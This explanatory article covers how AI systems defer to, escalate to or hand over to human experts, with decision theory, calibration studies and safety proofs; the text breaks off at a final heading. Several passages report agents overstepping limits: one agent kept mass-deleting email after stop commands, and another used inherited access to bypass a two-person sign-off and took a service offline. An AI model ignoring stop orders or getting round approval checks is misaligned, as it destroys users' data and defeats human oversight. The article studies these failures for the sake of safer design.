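# How AI systems turn to human experts and outside sources when they are unsure, and when that fails

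## What it means for an AI system to ask for help

An AI system sometimes faces a question it cannot settle by itself. It may lack a fact or instructions that cover the case, or the decision may belong to somebody else. Engineers build fallbacks that let the system ask a person, give up control, consult an outside source, or stop. These fallbacks matter more now that many AI systems are agents, programs that work through a task in several steps and change things along the way, such as files, bank balances or the position of a car.

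### Six steps

Suppose an online shop has an assistant, built on a language model, that can read orders and issue refunds. A customer bought two lamps at £90 each, and one arrived cracked. The parcel came thirty-four days ago, but she spent most of that time in hospital and opened it only yesterday. The shop's rules allow refunds for damage reported within thirty days, but they don't cover hospital stays. An assistant that handles this well goes through six steps, and it can go wrong at any of them.

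| Step | The refund, when it goes well | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the doubt | The assistant registers that the thirty-day rule may not settle this claim. | It applies the rule with full confidence and refuses. |
| 2. Choose whom or what to ask | It picks a supervisor, who has the authority to grant exceptions. | It keeps searching policy documents that do not contain the answer. |
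| 3. Put the question | It sends the dates, the reason for the delay, a photograph and the sum. | It sends "Approve £90?" and leaves out the dates. |
| 4. Wait safely | It tells the customer that a person will decide by tomorrow, and pays nothing yet. | It treats silence as a yes and pays. |
| 5. Receive the answer | The supervisor reads the case and approves a refund for one lamp. | The supervisor has forty requests waiting and approves without reading. |
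| 6. Resume or stop | The assistant pays £90 once and closes the case. | It refunds both lamps. |

An AI system's failure to notice that it needs help is the hardest failure to see from outside, because the system never asks a question. *τ-Voice* (2026) tests customer-service agents that speak. Its retail instructions tell the agent to deny requests that go against policy, and to transfer the user to a human if and only if the request is beyond the scope of the agent's actions. The late refund fits either description. An agent that treats it as against policy will politely refuse and never consider whom to ask.

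Another system or a person can detect that an AI agent needs help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. A separate algorithm monitored the AI's chats for signs of trouble and passed the risky ones to a human supervisor, who could also step in without an alert.

An AI agent may keep going even after a person has seen the problem and told it to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin to mass-delete her email. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and killed the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

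### Forms of asking

People use "asking for help" for several different things, and the lamp can show how they differ.

To *abstain* is to decline to answer or act, whether or not anyone else takes over. The assistant abstains if it tells the customer that it cannot decide her claim and leaves the matter there. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, describes abstention as a matter of degree, from a flat "I don't know" to an answer hedged with warnings. The survey gives three reasons for it: the question may have no clear answer, the model may not know the answer, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy.

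*Deferral* means sending a particular case to another decision-maker, usually a human expert, according to a set rule. The shop might use a program to score every claim and send those below a certain score to a refunds specialist. The specialist decides the lamp claim, the assistant keeps deciding other claims, and nobody has to write a question.

"Which of the two lamps is cracked?" is a *clarifying question*. The assistant asks for information it lacks, then carries on by itself. A clarifying question can't solve the thirty-day problem, because the customer cannot waive the shop's rule. That problem requires *escalation*, which means passing the decision, or a question about it, to a person with the authority to settle it. The supervisor may approve the payment and leave the assistant to make it.

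If the supervisor takes over the chat instead, that is a *handover*. The term covers the transfer of control, including what the receiving person learns on arrival and how long the transfer takes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum an agent should pass on: the original goal word for word, an account of what the agent has done and tried, the reason for escalating and the evidence for it, a saved state from which work can resume, and a proposed next step clearly labelled as a suggestion. A supervisor who receives only "customer unhappy, please assist" has to read the whole conversation while the customer waits.

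Any count of how often AI systems ask for help depends on what qualifies as asking. *SCOPE* (2026) turns written policies into small programs that check an agent's conduct, and one of its tests checks whether a customer-service reply really connected the user with a human. A live transfer passes, as does a support ticket that a specialist will handle or a statement that a human will be in touch. A refusal, an apology or a clarifying question fails. Giving a phone number also fails. A company could easily record that as a referral, but it leaves the customer to start again alone. The program then counts an error if the agent failed to escalate a case that warranted it or escalated one that didn't.

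Asking the customer for consent is another separate kind of request. In the 2024 retail policy of *τ-bench*, an earlier test of customer-service agents, the agent must list the details of any cancellation, return or exchange and get an explicit yes before it changes the database. The customer can confirm that she wants a refund, but she can't approve it herself.

Existing software often blurs these distinctions. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, complain that a system's records may not distinguish an abstention from a timeout, so nobody can later tell whether the system chose not to decide or crashed. Their draft standard, written at the company Brightbeam AI, has separate events for abstaining, escalating and handing off. It also has one for a short question with a deadline, fixed options and a default that applies if nobody replies. Whoever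 sets that default decides in advance what happens when the supervisor is unavailable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents and the standards around them, found no general protocol for recruiting, prioritising and verifying human work across institutions.

### Kinds of helper

Only a *person* with authority can make an exception for the customer in hospital. People are also the scarcest source of help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that work for one user. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether a coupon can be combined with a loyalty discount. Both agents have paused to wait for the same person.

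Sometimes the answer is already in a *document store*, a searchable collection such as the shop's handbook or its past decisions. Fetching documents or data from outside the model and using them to produce the answer is called *retrieval*. Retrieval avoids interrupting the supervisor, but the handbook may be out of date or may never have covered the point. The assistant cannot tell in advance whether the answer is there to find, though each failed search makes it less likely.

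A *live data service*, such as a courier's tracking system for a shop or a map for a driverless car, reports the current state of something. The tracking system can establish that a parcel arrived thirty-four days ago, but not whether the shop should be lenient. It can also be down, or wrong about which door the driver went to.

A *rule-checker* is a program that tests a proposed action against written rules, such as one blocking any late refund that lacks a supervisor's approval. It is fast and does not tire, but it covers only the cases someone thought to write rules for, and its protection depends on whom it identifies as acting. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. According to the incident study by Wang and colleagues, this access let Kiro bypass the two-person sign-off for production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China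 offline for about thirteen hours.

An *auditor* reviews the task only afterwards, perhaps weeks later, and with a good log can replay the refund from the first message to the payment, correct the customer's account and get the rule rewritten, but cannot stop the payment. That requires monitoring during the task, which Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends most strongly where the stakes are high and the action is hard to undo. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments and deleting records. The report warns that a poorly calibrated monitor can overwhelm the people it alerts or miss critical failures.

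### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If the assistant decides 100 refund claims with 90 per cent confidence in each decision, and about 90 of the decisions are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 75 are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

Suppose the shop sends every claim below 80 per cent confidence to a supervisor. (The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs compared with the supervisor's time.) If the assistant reports 90 per cent confidence on 100 claims but gets only 75 right, none of them go to the supervisor, and the shop makes 25 errors where it expected 10. An underconfident assistant sends the supervisor too many claims. If it reports 70 per cent confidence on 100 claims and would have got 95 right, the supervisor has to check all 100 to catch five errors.

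A well-calibrated assistant can still be bad at its job. One that is right 60 per cent of the time, and reports 60 per cent, is perfectly calibrated but mostly useful for knowing when to call someone else. Average calibration can also hide large errors on particular kinds of task. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) examined eight language models, older than today's best, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it chose to escalate. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80 per cent, close to its true accuracy of 78 per cent, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some judgements about toxic comments.

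Some doubts hardly show up in a confidence score. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguous cases from novel ones. A photograph of a crack is ambiguous if the damage could have happened in the delivery van or on the customer's stairs, and more photographs like it may not help. A claim for a hospital stay is novel if the system's training data contained nothing like it. A confidence score based on ordinary claims then has little relevant data behind it, but may still be high.

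### A short history

Pattern recognition, the study of programs that sort things into classes, had a "reject option" by 1970, when Chow and Hellman each analysed classifiers that could leave a case undecided. Rejecting more cases reduces errors on those the classifier keeps, but leaves more for someone else to handle. Engineers of control rooms and vehicles studied the human operator's role. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator and a computer might share control of undersea vehicles. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people the tasks that designers could not automate while taking away the practice those tasks require. Operators who ran a plant by hand, she noted, might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, which an operator summoned by an alarm has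 no time to do.

"Learning to defer" combined the two lines of work. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that the usual reject option applies the same penalty to every case passed on, as though the human were equally good at all of them. If a model is bad at spotting melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is worse, the model should answer despite its doubts. Their method trains the model to reduce the errors it and the human make as a team, though they tested it with partly simulated decision-makers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, supplied a training objective with firmer theoretical backing. Today's agents have more choices than any of these systems had. In the model of Wang, Liu and Wang, an agent can ask a question, work on the parts of the task that do not depend on the answer, keep searching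 meanwhile, and withdraw the question if the search succeeds.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof holds only for systems that meet its assumptions. Wang, Liu and Wang assume that human answers are correct and that the agent knows how likely a search is to succeed. Their results are therefore about how to divide one busy person's attention, and don't cover what happens when that person is wrong.

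In experiments, researchers can give many models the same case and change one detail at a time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju typically used 250 scenarios for each condition, enough to see what made a model more likely to escalate. Their tasks had two possible answers and fixed costs, and they used recorded human decisions in place of a live supervisor. Such experiments are well suited to testing whether a system notices its doubt, but less so to studying the wait for a reply and the reply itself.

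Answering those questions requires studying people. Alibaba's trial in August 2024 covered 680,676 chats and randomly assigned 647 service workers either to supervise the AI on some chats or to work without it. Random assignment makes it possible to attribute to the AI both shorter chats and lower customer ratings on the chats it was eligible to handle. Not all of the trial's findings have that support. Workers were better at rescuing chats where the AI had reached a technical limit than chats where the customer was already frustrated, but frustration was not randomly assigned, and the frustrated customers may have had worse problems to begin with. A rating is also a poor guide to whether the decision was right. Clinical studies often do better on that point because a biopsy or a later scan can show who was correct, though only for one disease and one set of patients at a time.

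Usage records and complaints come from real deployments, but they usually don't show the total number of uses. In the incident study by Wang and colleagues, attempts to stop, override, escalate or transfer failed to restore human control in 42 of 695 cases, or 6 per cent. That share doesn't estimate how often handovers fail, because people rarely report the ones that work. The collection also misses some published incidents. When the team checked 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection.

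An accident investigation can reconstruct a single failure almost second by second, including what a driverless car's remote helper saw and replied. It may reveal a fault that no experimenter had thought to test for, but it cannot show how often such failures happen. Reviews of laws and audits are broader but less detailed, and they show what organisations had to do and what they wrote down. Shahid and colleagues list human approval without reading among the problems their protocol cannot prevent, and such an approval looks the same in the log as a careful one.

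## When handing over pays: the decision theory

The online shop's threshold of 80 per cent confidence was only an example. The right threshold can be calculated from the costs of a question and a mistake.

### The threshold

Suppose asking a supervisor costs the shop £5 per claim, including the cost of the customer's wait, and a wrong decision costs £20. If the assistant has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a claim, deciding alone costs £6 on average (30 per cent of £20), so it should ask. If it has an 80 per cent chance, deciding alone costs £4 on average, so it should decide alone. Asking costs more when many systems ask at once, because customers wait longer.

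To put this generally, let p be the system's probability of being right, c the cost of asking and w the cost of an error. Assume for now that the supervisor is always right. Acting alone costs (1 − p)w on average and asking costs c, so asking is cheaper when

c < (1 − p)w

Dividing by w and rearranging gives

p < 1 − c/w

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. In the shop, an error is four times as bad as a question (w = 4c), so the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. If an error were fifty times as bad, the threshold would be 0.98. If a question were worse than an error, the system should never ask.

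This rule underlies the reject option. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's earlier *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) with a model that has a fixed penalty for declining. In that model, the best classifier declines a case when its expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty.

Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rate. If the shop raises its threshold slightly above 0.75, the additional claims it passes on each have about a 25 per cent chance of error, so passing on a hundred of them removes about 25 errors. Near 0.95, passing on another hundred removes only about five. Adding up these steps gives the error rate at any threshold. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, an engineer can therefore estimate its errors without knowing the right answers, by counting how many cases it rejects at each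 threshold.

### When the confidence is wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju restated the threshold in 2026 for agents built on language models, and worked out what happens when confidence is off by a constant amount. Suppose the assistant always reports its true probability p plus 10 points. With a threshold of 0.75, it asks only when p is below 0.65, so it decides claims between 65 and 75 per cent itself when it should have asked the supervisor. An assistant that reports 10 points too little asks whenever p is below 0.85, so it sends the supervisor claims between 75 and 85 per cent that it should have decided itself.

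They prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If the shop's claims ranged evenly from 50 to 100 per cent, doubling the bias from 10 points to 20 would quadruple the average cost, from 20p per claim to 80p. Twice as many claims would be misrouted, and the extra ones would be further from the cutoff for handing over, so each would cost more.

A constant bias is easy to correct once measured, by shifting the threshold by the same amount. A bias that varies between kinds of cases is harder to correct. GPT-5-mini, which was too cautious on some loans and too confident on some toxic comments, would need a different correction for each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of classifiers for remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

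Ranking cases by confidence can also put them in the wrong order. Say an assistant gets 90 of 100 claims right when its confidence is between 60 and 80 per cent, but only 80 of 100 when its confidence is higher. With the threshold at 60 per cent, it is right on 85 per cent of the claims it keeps. Raising the threshold to 80 per cent makes it ask more often and lowers its accuracy on the claims it keeps to 80 per cent.

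Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, calls such a band an inversion zone. Doku proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the kept cases if, and only if, no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it combined. Accuracy on the kept cases is a weighted average of accuracy in the lowest band and accuracy in the rest, so dropping that band lowers accuracy only if the band was more accurate than the rest. Doku grants that the condition is close to requiring that confidence "means what it should", and puts more weight on experiments about when the condition holds.

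One of these used a program that predicted film ratings and measured its confidence by how many past ratings it had. For users it had never seen, dropping the least confident quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. The measure failed when the program had to predict later ratings from earlier ones. Dropping a tenth of the predictions reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping a quarter raised it to 1.035, worse than dropping none. A long record of somebody's ratings helps little if their taste has changed. Disagreement among five separately trained copies of the program was a better guide, with only one small reversal. The shop could have the same trouble after changing couriers, because thousands of old claims would keep the assistant's confidence high.

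Passing this test doesn't make a system useful. Doku also tried a program that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. Its accuracy rose with each higher threshold, but to reach 93 per cent it could keep only 3 per cent of the cases.

### A helper who makes mistakes

In the example so far, the supervisor is always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju make the same assumption in their tests by counting the human's recorded decision as the right answer. Most helpers are sometimes wrong, so the shop may pay for a question and still get a wrong answer.

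Let q be the probability that the supervisor is right about the claim in hand. Asking now costs c for the attention plus (1 − q)w for the supervisor's own possible mistake. It is cheaper than acting alone when

c + (1 − q)w < (1 − p)w

which simplifies to

p < q − c/w

| Probability that the helper is right | Threshold if an error costs 4 questions | Threshold if an error costs 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
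| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

With the shop's costs, a supervisor who is right 95 per cent of the time lowers the threshold only a little, to 0.70, but one who is right 60 per cent of the time lowers it to 0.35. On a yes-or-no decision, a threshold of 0.35 amounts to never asking, since an assistant with a 35 per cent chance of being right should give the opposite answer. Asking is worthwhile only if the supervisor's chance of being right exceeds the assistant's by at least c/w, which is 25 percentage points here.

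Mozannar and Sontag proved that, if there is no penalty for asking, the model should pass a case on when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. They also allow for a penalty on each query, which gives the formula above. The formula gives equal weight to a supervisor's error and the assistant's. That is reasonable for a lamp, but may not be where a court would judge a doctor's mistake differently from a machine's.

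q is difficult to estimate because it is the helper's chance of being right on the case in hand, not her overall record. Suppose the supervisor would decide 950 of 1,000 claims correctly, getting 99 per cent of the 800 easy ones right and 79 per cent of the 200 hard ones. The assistant handles the easy claims itself, so only the hard ones reach her, and the relevant q is 0.79. The correct threshold is then 0.54, not 0.70. A shop that used her overall record would send her a hard claim on which the assistant had a 60 per cent chance of being right. Asking her would cost £9.20 on average (£5 for her time and £4.20 for the risk that she is wrong), while letting the assistant decide alone would cost £8.

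Even easy tasks show some of this unevenness. About fifty people labelled each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Mozannar and Sontag used those labels to simulate an average annotator, who was right 95 per cent of the time overall, but 98 per cent on horses and 91 per cent on cats.

A supervisor may also do better on the claims the assistant is unsure about than she does overall, if she can get information it lacks, for instance by telephoning the hospital. Madras and colleagues assume that the human has extra information of this kind. A shop can't tell from her overall accuracy whether she does better or worse on these claims, so it has to check a sample of the ones she receives.

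### Training the model and the rule together

One way to use the formula is to estimate p and q separately and compare them. Learning to defer instead trains a predictor jointly with a rule for passing cases on. For each training case, Madras and colleagues count the model's loss if it keeps the case and the human's loss if it passes the case on. If the human's expected loss is the same on every case, this reduces to Chow's rule. Under this approach, if the human's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should pass on fewer of that group's cases, even when its predictions for them are uncertain.

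Training the two parts together matters most when the model is too simple, or has too little data, to be good at everything. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. Joint training lets the model leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one better. In 200 simulations of this sort, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

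Their method treats "pass" as one more label. A program that sorts photographs into ten classes gets an eleventh output, and hands the photograph over when that output is the highest. Training always rewards the program for putting probability on the correct class, and also on "pass" if the expert got that photograph right. They prove that the best possible solution under this scheme matches the rule of comparing p with q. A limited model trained on limited data may not reach that solution, but the guarantee still has practical value. In one of their experiments on CIFAR-10, their version of the earlier method of Madras and colleagues never learned to defer.

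The gains from joint training vary a good deal. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five classes perfectly and guessed the rest, joint training reached 70 per cent accuracy, against 62 per cent for separate confidence estimates. With the simulated average annotator, the joint system handed over about half the images and reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.2 per cent for the annotator alone. On tweets that might contain hate speech, again with simulated experts, the two approaches performed almost equally well.

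Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert designed to be fair. Adding the fair expert and choosing between the two by comparing their confidence raised the gap to 0.449, about twice the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better.

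For each case, the training data for learning to defer must contain what the system would see, the right answer, and the expert's answer. Most organisations don't have this data. The shop's records hold supervisors' decisions only on escalated claims, so they provide little evidence of how supervisors would handle the others. Often the only "right answer" on file is the supervisor's own decision, so supervisors appear never to make mistakes. Estimation can fill part of the gap. Mozannar and Sontag trained a second model on a small set of expert answers to predict where the expert would err, and used its predictions for the remaining cases. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many decision-makers, on the grounds that people tend to make similar mistakes.

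### Deferral without training the rule

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) avoid most of this data collection in *No Need for Learning to Defer* by using conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answer with a set of plausible answers. An engineer first chooses a tolerable miss rate, say 5 per cent, and then uses cases with known answers to work out how unlikely an answer must be before the set excludes it. If new cases resemble the old ones, the set will contain the right answer at least 95 per cent of the time on average, though the method doesn't guarantee that rate for any particular case.

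If the set contains a single label, the system accepts it. If it contains several, the system passes the case to whichever expert has the best record of telling those labels apart. When a photograph of a skin lesion might show either a harmless mole or a melanoma, the system sends it to the dermatologist who is best at that distinction, even if she is mediocre on other conditions. Adding an expert to the team requires only a sample of that person's past answers.

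On CIFAR-10, with one standard image classifier, Bary and colleagues' system was right 99.2 per cent of the time and sent 49 per cent of images to people. The best learned rule was right 99.6 per cent of the time but sent every image to people. It also needed 50,000 labels from each expert, compared with 1,500 for their system. On a collection of skin images, their system was slightly more accurate than the best learned rule (89.6 against 89.2 per cent) but sent 39 per cent of images to people, compared with 15 per cent for the rule. Bary and colleagues attribute this difference in workload to the extra training that the learned rule's classifier received.

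These experts were partly or wholly artificial. The skin images came with no human answers, so Bary and colleagues invented nine experts with accuracies from 14 to 80 per cent. For CIFAR-10, they had real labels for the test images and generated the training answers from the annotators' typical confusions. The learned method also overtakes theirs at somewhere between about 11,000 and 26,000 labels per expert.

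Unlike the formula for a fallible helper, the conformal rule hands over every ambiguous case whether or not any expert is more likely than the model to be right, and it does not directly account for the cost of asking. It also assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases within a class, such as an unusual melanoma and a textbook one, so the difficulty of measuring q on hard cases applies here too.

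### Experts who change during the day

All these methods treat q as fixed for a given case. If the supervisor is right 95 per cent of the time in the morning and 80 per cent by late afternoon, the shop's threshold should fall from 0.70 to 0.55 over the day. The questions themselves may contribute to the decline. If each one tires her a little, a rule applied to one claim at a time is inadequate, because the assistant should sometimes keep a claim that falls just below the threshold so that she is fresher for a harder one later.

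*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that decides which cases to hand over to an expert who tires during a session. In the paper's model, the expert's accuracy rises to a peak during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. The expert's position on the curve depends on how many cases the system has handed over so far in the session, and cases the AI keeps add no fatigue. FALCON's inputs are the current case and that running total. It learns by trial and error to get as many cases right as possible over the whole session, within limits on the share it may hand over.

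Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, in sessions of 100 or 200 cases. Their score is roughly the average accuracy over every possible division of the work, from all human to all AI. On Cifar100, which has a hundred classes of everyday images, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best rival method scored 71.0. Its lead on the other three sets, which included slides of colon tissue, was between 0.9 and 1.5 points. The lead depended heavily on how fast the expert tired. When each method could train on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON led by 5.0 points with an expert who tired rapidly, but by only 0.8 with one who stayed sharp.

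Every expert in these tests was simulated. In the main Cifar100 test, the expert's accuracy declined towards a minimum of only 40 to 50 per cent. A check described as a real-world human study took a published curve for people reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings, and applied it to the colon slides. FALCON again did best, but no person read the slides for this check. The model also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session, even after a break.

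*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) allows the expert's accuracy to change over time for any reason. Its deferral rule compares the model's probability of being right with the expert's at that moment. One version learns a separate rule for each position in the sequence. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step and receives as input whether the expert's last checked answer was right. This feedback is available only for cases the system handed over.

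For CIFAR-10, Mou and colleagues simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. The recurrent version raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a rule that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with 200 answers per person the smallest gain could be due to chance. This replay is the best evidence in the group that the method works on human behaviour, but the three annotators were far from typical. Mou and colleagues chose them from the 18 annotators, out of 2,571, whose accuracy had dropped by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session.

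For their chest X-ray test, they took the pattern of drift from a study of trainee radiologists' reports over the working week and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists, between about 70 and 89 per cent. At that scale the drift was too small to change who should decide, so they exaggerated it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy swung between 50 and 100 per cent. They call this a stress test. The time-aware system then improved its average score from 0.792 to 0.836 on a measure of how well it ranks patients with a condition above those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third test, which used tweets and invented experts, showed gains of about one percentage point.

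The formula explains why the realistic drift made no difference. A change in q matters only when it changes whether asking the expert is the better choice. A radiologist whose accuracy falls from 88 to 82 per cent is still worth asking if the model's accuracy is 70 per cent and asking takes little time or money. Tracking fatigue is most useful when the expert and the system are about equally accurate.

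Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from learning when the expert usually performs well or badly. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, although feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. A system that stops consulting a tired expert also stops receiving evidence about her, so it cannot detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check.

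## Proofs about agents that ask a mentor or accept being stopped

The shop could count a wrong refund as a £20 loss and earn the money back later. A surgical robot cannot make up for a fatal cut by operating well afterwards, and it cannot learn which cuts are fatal by trying them. Theorists have therefore proved what an agent can guarantee if it may ask a person, whom they call a mentor, before acting. Other proofs concern whether an agent would let a person stop it. All these proofs make assumptions about the person, the agent and the world, some of which are hard to meet.

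### Answering only when certain

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a strict standard for a learning program. The program must answer each question to within a set margin of the truth or output "I don't know", after which it sees the true answer, possibly with some noise. One answer outside the margin fails the whole run, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a fixed bound, whatever the questions and their order.

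Their example is a bar with one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out, but doesn't know who the two are. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs. The program keeps a list of the pairs that fit every outcome so far. If they all imply the same result for tonight's guests, it predicts that result. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", observes the outcome and removes every pair that implied the wrong result. Each "I don't know" removes at least one pair, so the program gives that answer at most 89 times. A program that memorised guest lists might give it 1,024 times.

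This certainty depends on the true explanation being on the list. Suppose the bar really has two troublemakers, Ann and Bob. Once the program has settled on Ann, it will confidently predict a quiet evening whenever she stays home, even if Bob is there.

Never guessing can also require a very large number of "I don't know" answers. For example, a program might have to learn which of 40 possible conditions must all hold for a claim to be approved. If it guesses "no" when unsure, it learns the rule after at most 41 mistakes. By the formula that Li and colleagues give, a program that must never be wrong may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of a million times. Noisy answers raise the number further. Li and colleagues' method needs 738 tosses to estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

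### Asking before something irreversible

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm). The agent's score is the product of those chances, which is its chance of getting through the whole series without a catastrophe. Even a low average risk adds up over a long series. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk, has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

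The agent has two aims. As the series gets longer, its chance of avoiding catastrophe should approach the mentor's, and the share of situations in which it asks for help should fall towards zero.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, no agent can both ask rarely and avoid catastrophe. For example, a range of situations might be divided into many narrow sections, where the right action in one section is unrelated to the right action in the next. An agent that asks rarely must guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk because the sections are narrow, but over a long series the risks build up to near-certain catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

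The positive result depends on the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a family of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn from examples. It also depends on *local generalisation*, the assumption that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.

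Suppose a radiologist has told an agent that reads X-rays to leave a 3.0 mm spot alone and to biopsy an 8.0 mm one. An ordinary learning program proposes an action for each new spot. The agent follows the proposal only if the radiologist has chosen that action for a spot within 0.5 mm of the new one's size.

| New spot | Proposed action | Nearest spot for which the radiologist chose that action | What the agent does |
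|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 mm | Leave alone | 3.0 mm (0.1 mm away) | Leaves it alone |
| 5.5 mm | Biopsy | 8.0 mm (2.5 mm away) | Asks; the radiologist chooses a biopsy |
| 5.2 mm | Biopsy | 5.5 mm (0.3 mm away) | Orders a biopsy |
| 5.3 mm | Leave alone | 3.0 mm (2.3 mm away) | Asks |

The 5.3 mm spot differs in size by only 0.2 mm from one on file, but the radiologist chose to biopsy that one, so the earlier case doesn't support leaving this one alone.

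If each millimetre of difference adds at most 2 percentage points of risk, a wrong decision within the 0.5 mm limit adds at most 1 point. The learning program keeps wrong proposals rare, partly by asking occasional questions at random, and the distance limit caps the risk each one adds. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the limit is tighter for longer series, the total added risk and the share of questions both fall to zero as the series get longer.

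The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also do useful work, in a world where each action affects what comes next and nothing resets. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it again asks questions less often over time. The proof compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and acted independently, so an agent that ruins its surroundings is not excused for the low rewards available afterward.

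The rates are slow. Ignoring constant factors, the 2025 formula gives about 32,000 questions in a million steps if one number describes each situation, 530,000 if ten numbers do, and 930,000 if a hundred do. Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Part of the problem is that their agent starts with no knowledge, and they expect that giving it a set of examples at the start would help considerably.

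The mentor in these proofs always answers in time and never changes her policy. She need not be good, because the theorems guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as she does. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent simply follows the answer. Its learner pays for experts' answers and learns how to correct each expert's answers, though the proof assumes that the best correction for each expert follows one fixed rule.

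*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and gives the agent a safe option of doing nothing, worth zero. Acting can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. An agent that always acts on the first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. Doing nothing is safe but doesn't reveal what acting would have brought. If every situation is far from any familiar one, no algorithm can learn safely when to act, and the agent should keep doing nothing. The paper's method explores outwards from familiar situations, and its guarantee requires that situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An agent waiting for its supervisor to reply also has to choose between acting and doing nothing, on a smaller scale.

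These methods need an exact measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment that tested whether existing detectors come close to providing one. Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It collected the coin about 95 per cent of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor. Several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than handing over at random. One of the two best methods handed over with a fixed probability at every step, so the mentor was more likely to take over the longer a level lasted. Plaut notes that this worked only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

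### A pessimistic agent

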